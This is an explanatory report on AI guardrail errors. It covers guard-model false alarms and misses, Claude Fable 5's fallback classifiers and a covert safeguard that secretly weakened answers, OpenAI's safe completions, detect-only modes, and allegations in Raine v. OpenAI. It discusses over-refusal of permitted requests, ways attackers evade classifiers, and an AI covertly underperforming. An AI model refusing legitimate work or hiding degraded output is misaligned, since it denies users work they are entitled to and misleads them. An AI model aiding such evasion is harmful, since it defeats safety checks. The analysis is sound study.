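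Developers can also download a guard model and run it themselves. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested four of these models, and general-purpose language models acting as filters, on about 1,400 texts from seven existing test sets. Half the texts were harmful.

The general-purpose models had very different error rates. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones, whereas OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. The more recent gpt-5.4-mini flagged about 10% and missed 19%. All four guard models had false-alarm rates below 33%, the average for the six open general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it doesn't cover some of those texts.

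The form of the question can change the results too. Hu asked the general-purpose models to answer with one letter for "flag" and another for "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, four of the 12 combinations of model and test set switched from mostly flagging too much to mostly flagging too little, or the reverse. A developer who writes a filter prompt should test that exact prompt, since published figures for the same model may not apply.

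Some guard models miss fairly few harmful prompts and also raise fairly few false alarms. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models and reports that PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. Blocking one harmless request in 11 would still be intolerable in most products, but the rate in use may be much lower because test sets usually contain more borderline material than ordinary traffic.

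*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports a guard that blocked between 76% and 81% of harmless requests chosen to be hard to classify. The paper treats this figure as a measure of availability, since a service that rejects most of someone's requests is effectively down for that person. It also cites an attack that makes invisible changes to ordinary images so that a guard flags them. An attacker could use these false alarms to disrupt a service until its operators switch the guard off.

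Developers of filters do not always publish how often their filters raise false alarms. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reviewed six published defences against prompt injection, where an attacker slips instructions into text that the model reads. Only three came with a usable false positive rate. For the other three, a buyer could see how many attacks they stop but not how much ordinary work they would interrupt.

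### Refusal rates on real traffic

Anthropic tested an early version of its weapons filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai (Sharma et al., 2025). The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With so few extra refusals, the true increase could plausibly have been anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

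Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs. The last column shows how many serious weaknesses hired testers found per million attempts to break through.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
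| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe first, classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

In about 198,000 attempts, the testers found only one serious weakness in the last design, so its lead over the two designs above it is uncertain.

The third design, which checks in two stages, reduced the filter's compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the second. A newer, more efficient large classifier accounted for a factor of three, leaving about 1.8 for the other changes, including the two-stage check. The small classifier still had to read everything and used about 77% of the remaining compute.

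The fourth design replaced the small classifier with a probe of the main model's internal signals, which takes much less compute. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score combined the results of the probe and the second-stage classifier. If the first design in the table added about as much to the compute needed to run the model as the 2025 version did, the fourth would add less than 1%.

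It is less clear that two stages reduce refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but in their own table the older design refuses only 0.073% of queries, and the final design refuses slightly more than the two before it. The 2025 figure is also a share of conversations, while the later ones are shares of queries, and a filter has many chances to raise an alarm in a long conversation. Most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore seems to come from something other than the two-stage check.

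These figures are not false positive rates, because some of the flagged queries were presumably real attempts to get help with weapons. At 0.05%, the final design would flag 500 queries in a million, and Anthropic does not report how many of these were harmless. The harmless ones would also be spread unevenly across users. In an earlier comparison, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

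### Who is wrongly blocked

People who write about their own identity are among those most exposed to false alarms. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation APIs. The APIs often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech, so they flagged too much content related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They also flagged replies that argued against hate speech, and slurs that members of a group had reclaimed.

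All five providers also missed hate speech in coded language, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. A filter can therefore wrongly block someone's post about their own life and let through abuse aimed at the same person. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

Two examples from Hu's test show how this happens. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless text that mentions sexuality, in which someone describes coming out to their parents as the hardest and most freeing thing they have ever done. OLMo-2-7B passed a hostile text that contains no slur, in which the writer says that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

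Evidence on dialects is weaker. Hu uses only English texts and does not break down the results by dialect or social group. The finding about reclaimed slurs suggests that filters may misread how some communities talk among themselves, but it does not measure how often speakers of a particular dialect get blocked.

Customers' reports to Microsoft show what can go wrong in other languages, but not how often. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, Pierre-Yves (2025) describes instructing a chatbot in French to begin by asking whether users preferred the formal or the informal word for "you". The filter labelled this instruction as medium-severity sexual content. Pierre-Yves found false alarms significantly more frequent in French than in English, although Microsoft trained and tested its classifiers in both. A Microsoft staff member replied that the filter might be more sensitive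 in French.

A false refusal in another language may also come from the model. Yoshioka (2025), in *Azure OpenAI: "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request"*, found that GPT-4.1 refused a prompt containing only the Japanese word for dorayaki, a sweet pancake with bean paste. It accepted the word when Yoshioka wrote the first part in Japan's other phonetic script. Yoshioka had already turned off the content filters, and Microsoft staff attributed the refusal to the model's built-in safety behaviour.

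Measuring over-refusal is harder outside English. OR-Bench's original tool for recognising refusals works only in English. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* added lists of French and German phrases taken from models' actual refusals, because translating the English phrases could miss some that models use in those languages. A company that tests its product with an English-only tool could overlook refusals that its French customers often see.

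Some blocks that look like mistakes follow from the filter's own definitions. Microsoft rates history and journalism as "safe" in general, but its violence category puts historical references to genocide and the Holocaust at medium severity, even when they contain no endorsement. The standard setting blocks content at that level. In the thread that Pierre-Yves started, Dinidu de Alwis was trying to summarise reports on the war in Sri Lanka and wrote that the filter immediately flagged half the content for violence. The classifier may have been applying its definitions correctly. A historian in this position needs a different definition or a higher threshold, because a more accurate classifier would still block the material.

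Microsoft's medium level for sexual content includes text about sex work as a career, even without sex scenes. Its medium level for self-harm includes a person's wish to self-harm or personal experience of it, although a request for professional help can count as low. The standard setting could therefore block conversations central to the work of a charity that advises sex workers or a clinic whose patients describe suicidal thoughts.

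In medicine, a message blocked by a guardrail may be the one that shows a patient is in danger. The vaccination assistant, the self-harm agent and the dictation software for psychiatrists were all clinical tools, and their developers complained about false alarms. Yet restrictive filters are commonly recommended for such tools. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, finds no single best guardrail and recommends a permissive filter for consumer chat and a restrictive one for clinical tools, where a single miss may be unacceptable. A clinic needs a filter that catches dangerous answers without blocking patients' descriptions of their symptoms, and a stricter threshold on every message cannot do both.

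### What a narrower filter misses

Narrowing a filter to reduce false alarms is likely to make it miss more harmful content. Studies that measure both errors on the same systems mostly support this. In Le Jeune and colleagues' test, the two systems with no false alarms, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective, caught only 8 and 7 of the 68 unsafe conversations. In Hu's test, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest false alarm rate of the ranked general-purpose models and the highest miss rate.

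A model that misses more harmful content can still be the better choice. Hu calculated which model's errors would do the least total damage under different assumptions. OLMo-2-7B did best when at most 5% of the content was harmful, even though it misses more than half of harmful content. Models that miss less did better when Hu counted a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

Adjusting a single classifier's threshold trades one kind of error, false alarms or misses, for the other, but switching to a better classifier can reduce both. In Unit 42's test, Platform 2 caught nearly as many jailbreaks as Platform 3 with about a twentieth of the false alarms. In Hu's test, Qwen2.5-32B flagged 19% of harmless texts and missed 9% of harmful ones, compared with 40% and 10% for Mistral-7B. Anthropic's later designs refused fewer queries than the first design in the table, and testers found fewer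 serious weaknesses in them. So a company with too many false alarms should compare other filters on its own traffic before accepting more misses.

When the input filter misses a harmful request, the main model may still refuse it. Unit 42 found that the models declined many of the jailbreaks that got past the input filters. A narrower input filter is therefore less risky than its miss rate suggests, provided that the model is good at refusing. The output filters helped less, stopping two harmful answers on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. They often had nothing to stop, but Unit 42 also saw harmful answers get past them.

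For the groups in Hartmann and colleagues' study, loosening the threshold would let through more posts about being gay or Muslim, but also more coded abuse of gay and Muslim people. Tightening it would block more of both. To reduce both false alarms and missed abuse, the provider has to train a classifier that relies less on the names of groups and more on what the text says about them.

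## Sending flagged requests to a weaker model or giving a partial answer

When a guardrail flags a request, a product can hand it to a less capable model or give an answer that leaves out the dangerous details. Either can work out better on average than blocking when the guardrail is unsure, because a harmless user still gets some help. Anthropic chose to fall back to a weaker model for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and changed the classifiers behind the fallback several times over the next five months. OpenAI has trained its models to give partial answers since GPT-5 in 2025.

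### Fallback at the launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted organisations, but with extra classifiers. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed three areas that they covered:

- **Cybersecurity:** finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and offensive hacking more broadly.
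- **Biology and chemistry:** most requests on either subject.
- **Distillation:** attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic called an answer from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

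According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company's own apps switched models automatically, but the API blocked the request and returned a reason. Developers had to write their own fallback or opt in to Anthropic's, and if they did neither, their users got refusals. Even in the apps, Opus can block the request under its own safeguards. Anthropic advises users to edit the message and try again if that happens.

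Fallback protects the public only if the weaker model is much less dangerous. Anthropic reported that the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks. However, in this test Fable blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the classifiers. With fallback switched on, an attacker would get any help that Opus 4.8 could give and did not refuse, so the system card puts Fable's performance on cybersecurity tasks close to that of Opus 4.8.

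Anthropic designed the biology classifier to catch nearly everything. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. The company was no longer sure this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy better than specialised models did, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

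A student's question about cell division could therefore be sent to Opus even though the classifier was working as designed. Anthropic counts such cases as false positives, but a classifier that followed its rules more accurately would still have flagged them, so the rules had to change.

Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for better rules would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, described the launch settings as "deliberately more conservative" and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline over time.

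The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the decision to release Fable with broad classifiers, arguing that the realistic alternative was for users to have Opus for all of their requests instead of about 5%. This is a good argument for someone who asks separate questions in Anthropic's app, since a fallback leaves them no worse off than before the launch. It is weaker for a developer whose program gets a refusal, or for someone whose long task breaks off halfway.

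### What users found blocked

Early complaints were mostly about biology. thezvi called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad, and could not ask Fable about its own system card. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Two months later, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quoted a user's joke that Fable still refused to explain how babies are made. Constantin also reported that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped mid-task.

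*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects independent test results showing that the fallbacks were unevenly distributed. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable twice, once with Opus answering the flagged questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure.

| Test | Opus answers flagged questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
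| Vals Index (economically useful tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On the science test, Fable dropped from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point gap means that Opus correctly answered more than a third of all the questions in Fable's place. Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A guardrail can therefore interrupt under 5% of sessions on average while interrupting scientists constantly and hardly affecting anyone else.

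By the same figures, someone who asked Fable graduate-level science questions in Anthropic's app would have got correct answers to most of them, while a program with no fallback would have failed on at least 37.6%. On questions like these, a harmless user loses very little from a fallback compared with a block.

Sending flagged requests to a weaker model may reduce performance more in long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test in which models work through long assignments with tools, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards sent some or all of the work to Opus. Part of this gap could be because the diverted tasks were harder. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the tasks on its own.

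Testers also had trouble telling which model had answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs. A developer who saved only the answers could credit Fable with work that Opus had done.

### The hidden safeguard on AI development

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that gave users no notice. It applied to work on frontier AI models, such as building the systems used to train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could speed up developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the company wanted a way to stop people who would ignore the terms.

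Flagged requests stayed with Fable, which gave a less useful answer. According to the original system card, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, using "steering vectors" to push the model's internal signals in a chosen direction, or applying a small amount of extra training. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

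Researchers found the paragraph in the 319-page document within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported criticism from open-source developers and from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself because Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else, which he thought would increase the imbalance of power.

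Anthropic backed down within 48 hours. It told Goldman on 10 June that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and it revised the system card the next day. Requests about frontier AI development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for refusing them.

Anthropic warned that a visible safeguard would cause more false positives. An attacker who sees the notice can keep rewording the request until Fable answers, learning something from each attempt about what the classifier recognises. To resist this, the classifier has to flag a wider range of requests, including some ordinary machine-learning work. With a hidden safeguard, the attacker gets a poor answer and can't easily tell whether the safeguard caused it, so Anthropic could aim the hidden version at a much narrower set of requests. The company did not say how many more false positives the visible version would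 cause.

Honest users can't detect a hidden safeguard either. Someone who gets a strange answer about training a model may waste days looking for a mistake in their own work. They won't know to switch to another model or report a false positive. In its statement on the reversal, Anthropic asked users to report mistaken flags because the reports help it tune the classifiers. Its hidden safeguard would have produced almost no such reports, which also makes the 0.03% estimate hard for outsiders to check.

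thezvi argued that the damage from a hidden safeguard spreads well beyond the requests it touches. If people worry about secret interference in 3% of their queries, that is worse than a visible fallback in 0.3%, even though the hidden safeguard acts on only 0.03%. These percentages were illustrations, apart from Anthropic's 0.03%, and nobody had measured how many users were worried. But the reaction to the system card suggests that the worry was common among AI researchers, most of whom the safeguard would never have affected.

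thezvi also pointed out that every AI company limits its models through training in ways that users cannot see. That is true, and it makes the line between a hidden safeguard and an ordinary trained model less sharp than some critics implied. A customer can at least test a trained model on typical work before paying for it, though. A hidden classifier could start weakening the answers halfway through a project, when the work moves into a flagged area.

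Making the safeguard visible did not satisfy people who shared Howard's objection. *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, criticised the limits on AI development even when users were notified of them, and compared them to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing applications.

### Changes to the classifiers from July to November

Fable was off the market for part of June because the US government had imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. When Fable returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, noted that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

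Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on 7 August. The classifier learns from a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to flag (separate from the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour). Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful content and research that could be used for harm.

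Anthropic's illustration of the change places requests on a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Dual-use research is next to the harmful end. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, can be a step towards a live vaccine or a weapon. The next part of the line is a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless but that Anthropic blocks anyway. The August update narrowed this margin. Fable could now help far more often with lab results, symptoms, schoolwork and clinical tasks, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

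Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Total fallbacks fell much less for some products, because biology was only one of the triggers. If biology caused a fifth of a product's fallbacks, cutting those by 85% would reduce the total by 17%. A programmer whose requests kept triggering the cybersecurity classifier would have noticed no improvement.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Fable 5.1 and told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. The announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, elsewhere describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different quantity because interventions also include correct blocks. Part of the drop in interventions also came from a policy change. Fable could now look for weaknesses in software, though not write programs to exploit them, so requests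 that the old rules would have correctly blocked were now allowed.

In its September announcement, Anthropic repeated the 85% reduction for biology that it had reported in August, measured against Fable 5's launch. It now described the reduction as applying to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, rather than to biology fallbacks in general. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported the 85% figure alongside the new cybersecurity figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 adds that the model's cybersecurity safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

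Fable 5.2 followed in November and had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these two categories made up nearly all the blocks, cybersecurity must have accounted for about three quarters of them under Fable 5.1 (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%). Fable 5.2 still sends penetration testing (security staff attacking a system to find its weaknesses) to Opus 4.8 and most biology research to Opus 5.

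The September figure is for sessions in Claude Code, while the November figure covers blocks across three products, so the two 60% cuts can't simply be multiplied to conclude that 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks remain. The real reduction for any group of users could be quite different.

### Whether the classifiers missed more

A drop in fallbacks is an improvement only if the classifier still catches harmful requests. Suppose the old biology classifier flagged 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the new one flags 150. Anthropic could report an 85% drop however many of the harmful requests are among the 150. If all ten are, the update removed only false alarms, but if only four are, six harmful requests now reach the stronger model.

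An outsider would need the miss rate to tell them apart, but Anthropic did not give it in its August or September announcements. The table shows what the company reported about each kind of error.

| Date in 2026 | Change | False alarms and fallbacks | Missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of an outside bug bounty |
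| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | More flags on harmless coding, with no figure | Over 99% of attempts with one known technique blocked |
| 7 August | New biology rules | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | A statement that harmful and dual-use research still generally triggers the classifier |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | No critical-severity jailbreak found |
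| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | A statement that the safeguards are as robust as before |

The July figure comes closest to a miss rate, but it covers only one technique, which was already known to Anthropic. The searches for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on a wide range of harmful requests, are useful evidence but don't measure a miss rate. A classifier can resist every such method and still miss some individual requests. The June search was also less reassuring than it looks in the table, because the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short period of testing. Anthropic tested the September safeguards further, with help from outside organisations, and its system card for Fable 5.1 has separate sections on their coverage and robustness.

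Anthropic also had commercial reasons to reduce false alarms. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that its users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Because customers notice every false alarm but can't see misses, a company under this pressure should publish both error rates for the same test, before and after each change. Security may justify keeping some details of the misses private, but an overall rate would give an attacker little help.

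### OpenAI's safe completions

Fallback has a different model answer the request, whereas OpenAI's "safe completions" keep the same model and limit what the answer contains. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, and OpenAI first used it in GPT-5.

OpenAI previously trained its models to judge whether a request was harmful, then either answer it fully or refuse. This works badly when the same words could come from a harmless or a harmful user. One of OpenAI's examples is a question about how much electric current it takes to ignite a firework. A student might ask this for homework, and so might someone building a bomb. The model either gives both of them exact figures or refuses both, depending on whether it assumes good or bad intentions.

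The safe-completions approach assesses the content of the answer rather than who is asking or what they intend. The model should be as helpful as it can within the safety rules. In the firework example, it can explain the general safety issues and refer the user to the manufacturer's documentation, but leave out the exact figures.

OpenAI teaches this through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score multiplies a rating for helpfulness by a rating for safety. With invented numbers, the firework question might work out like this:

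| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation without the figures | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Because the ratings are multiplied, an answer with a safety rating of zero scores zero however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but scores poorly, so the model learns to offer something useful. Minor violations lower the score less than serious ones, which should also make the remaining mistakes less serious.

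The researchers compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was more helpful, and it was safer on dual-use questions in particular. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less severe. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the better evidence is a controlled experiment in which the researchers trained comparable models with each method. The results pointed in the same direction. OpenAI ran both comparisons on its own models, and the safety ratings depend on its own rules about what an answer may contain.

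Safe completions, like a model's own refusals, have no threshold for a customer to adjust and return no error code for a developer to count. To find out how often the model withholds something, a developer has to read the answers or have another model classify them.

If flagged requests go to a weaker model, an attacker may extract all the dangerous information it contains, but it contains less than a strong model. A strong model that gives partial answers still contains that information, and an attacker can piece it together by asking several narrow questions whose answers might each be acceptable alone. For the most dangerous subjects, a company can combine partial answers with a classifier that checks the whole conversation.

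A partial answer can also mislead honest users if it doesn't indicate that something is missing. A nurse who asks about the risks of a drug combination might mistake a deliberately general answer for a complete one. This is the same problem as with Anthropic's hidden safeguard, except that here the model leaves out details instead of deliberately doing worse work. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to explain why it refuses and to suggest safe alternatives. A partial answer needs a similar explanation, which could be a single sentence.

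### How people react to refusals and partial answers

Experiments suggest that people much prefer a partial answer to a bare refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 request-response pairs. The response strategies included flat refusal and partial compliance, which gives general information without details that someone could act on. Partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusal.

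The user's motive had very little effect on their reaction, and the wording and content of the response mattered far more. People with harmless motives were not much more offended by a refusal than people with harmful ones. This supports OpenAI's decision to focus on the answer, but it also means that the people a company wants to stop may like a partial answer as much as everyone else does. The safety of a partial answer depends on what it contains, which satisfaction scores don't measure.

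Zheng, Hu and colleagues also examined nine leading models and found that they rarely gave partial answers without being told to. Training may be part of the reason. Developers often use a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, to teach the main model which answers people prefer. The six reward models in the study scored partial answers lower than the participants' reactions justified.

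When a product has to refuse a request, the way it refuses affects how users react. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one about tasks the model couldn't do and one about tasks its rules forbade. Participants found a brief refusal without a reason the most frustrating and least useful. They generally liked refusals that directed them to something else the model could help with.

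Participants in such studies mostly judge single responses, with little at stake. A security engineer with a deadline may care less about a polite tone than about whether the answer leaves out the detail they need. Neither experiment tested a switch to a weaker model, so we don't know from them whether Fable's users would have preferred a weaker model's answer over a partial one from Fable. A company that offers both could find out by comparing how often people finish their tasks with each, as well as how they rate the answers.

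## Flagging without blocking, and review by people

A product can also answer a flagged request in full and record the flag in a log, which a developer may check later, or send it to a queue for human reviewers. This avoids interrupting harmless users, but the flag provides no protection until someone acts on it.

### Detect-only mode

In detect-only mode, a guardrail checks everything as usual and records its alarms but blocks nothing. Google and Amazon offer this mode to their business customers.

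Customers can apply Model Armor, Google's guardrail service, to individual requests through a template of settings, or to a whole project through "floor settings", which set a minimum level of protection for requests to Google's Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the command that turns on floor settings for the model platform starts them in "inspect only" mode, which blocks nothing. The customer has to run a second command to switch to "inspect and block", and has to enable Google's logging service to see what the guardrail found.

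The floor settings also don't guarantee a minimum level of protection, because a template attached to a request overrides them, and a developer can set a template to inspect only. If a developer tests with such a template and forgets to remove it, requests that use it will go through unblocked even if the project's floor settings are set to block. Google's ordinary safety filters won't block them either, because the platform ignores those filters when a request has a template.

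Customers of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails choose an action separately for prompts and for answers. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three: block the content, mask it (only for sensitive information such as names), or detect it. In detect mode, the guardrail takes no action but reports what it found in a "trace", a technical record returned with the response.

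In Amazon's example, the trace reports violence with low confidence and gives the action as "none". The filter's strength is High, so in normal use it would have blocked the text despite the low confidence. If the customer thinks the text is harmless, Amazon suggests lowering the strength to Medium or Low, testing again, and only then turning on blocking. (Unlike Microsoft's, Amazon's High is its strictest setting.)

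### Measuring false alarms before enforcement

Detect-only mode is most useful for measuring, before a guardrail blocks anything, how many harmless requests it would block. Anthropic tested the last of its weapons filters this way on real traffic.

Suppose a company runs a guardrail at its strictest setting, in detect-only mode, on 200,000 requests. The guardrail flags 1,000 of them, and staff read all 1,000.

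| Guardrail's confidence | Alarms | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Medium | 200 | 30 | 170 |
| Low | 700 | 10 | 690 |

Blocking only high-confidence alarms would stop 60 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones. Adding the medium-confidence alarms would stop 30 more harmful requests and 170 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. Adding the low-confidence alarms makes sense only if a miss is at least 69 times as bad. The company can compare all three settings from one trial because the strictest setting records everything the others would have caught.

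The trial reveals much less about misses, since nobody has read the other 199,000 requests. If 100 of those were harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 40% chance of including any of them. Testing the guardrail on examples known to be harmful takes less work, although real attacks may look different. The company also won't learn how users react to being blocked until it starts blocking.

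The main danger of a detect-only trial is that nobody ends it. People complain about a guardrail that blocks too much, but not about one that only detects, and a dashboard full of alarms can make it look as if the guardrail is protecting users. Before the trial starts, the company should set an end date and decide who will choose the final setting. Afterwards, someone should check that blocking works. Google Cloud recommends sending a prompt that breaks the rules and looking for a block reason in the response.

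A company may also have good reasons to leave a category in detect-only mode permanently, for example if nearly all the alarms in that category are false. But it then needs to decide who reads the alarms and what they can do about them.

### Flags in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* called it the first suit of its kind against the company. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* details what the family's lawyers believe OpenAI's moderation system recorded. Its figures are allegations, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death.

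According to the complaint, the system scored every message and uploaded image for self-harm and other harmful content, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm.

| Confidence that the message concerned self-harm | Messages flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% or lower | 196 |
| Above 50%, up to 90% | 158 |
| Above 90% | 23 |

The family's lawyers say that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16, but OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

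If these figures are right, a lower threshold would not have helped much, because a product that acted only on scores above 90% would still have had 23 occasions to act. The problem was that no action was tied to the flag. The lawyers contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal of requests for copyrighted text and for images that broke OpenAI's content policy.

The lawyers also allege that on the morning of his death, Adam uploaded a photograph of the means he was about to use, and the system scored it 0% for self-harm. A classifier that judges each image separately has little evidence of risk in such a photograph, but the earlier messages made its meaning clear. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations and would have found a pattern of growing isolation, research into methods and practice attempts.

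However, ending the conversation may also be unsafe, because someone who mentions suicide and gets an error message may not tell anyone else. According to the complaint, ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm when it was released in 2022. In May 2024, OpenAI told the model to give such users "a space" to feel heard and not to quit the conversation. In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

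The lawyers say the company made these changes to keep users engaged. The wording alone doesn't establish that motive, because a company that didn't want to abandon people in distress might have written similar instructions. The more serious allegation is that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods and offered to draft a suicide note. A product can block such content and still keep talking to someone in crisis.

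A study described by Fortune (2025) suggests where the line between flagging and blocking could go. McBain and colleagues asked psychiatrists and clinical psychologists to assign risk levels to 30 questions about suicide. General questions about statistics were low risk, requests for advice by someone with suicidal thoughts were medium risk, and specific questions about methods were high risk. The three chatbots in the study regularly refused the six riskiest questions, but their responses varied when high-risk questions were slightly more indirect. A single threshold for all questions about self-harm would treat requests for help too much like requests for methods.

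### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI responded in court in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but said it was "not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safety filters.

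Both sides' numbers could be correct. A helpline recommendation is a mild response that the user can ignore. The model may also have written the 100 recommendations without any signal from the moderation system, so we can't conclude that OpenAI responded to about a quarter of the 377 flags. If Adam disguised his intentions, that could explain why the system missed some messages, but not why the ones it flagged had so little effect.

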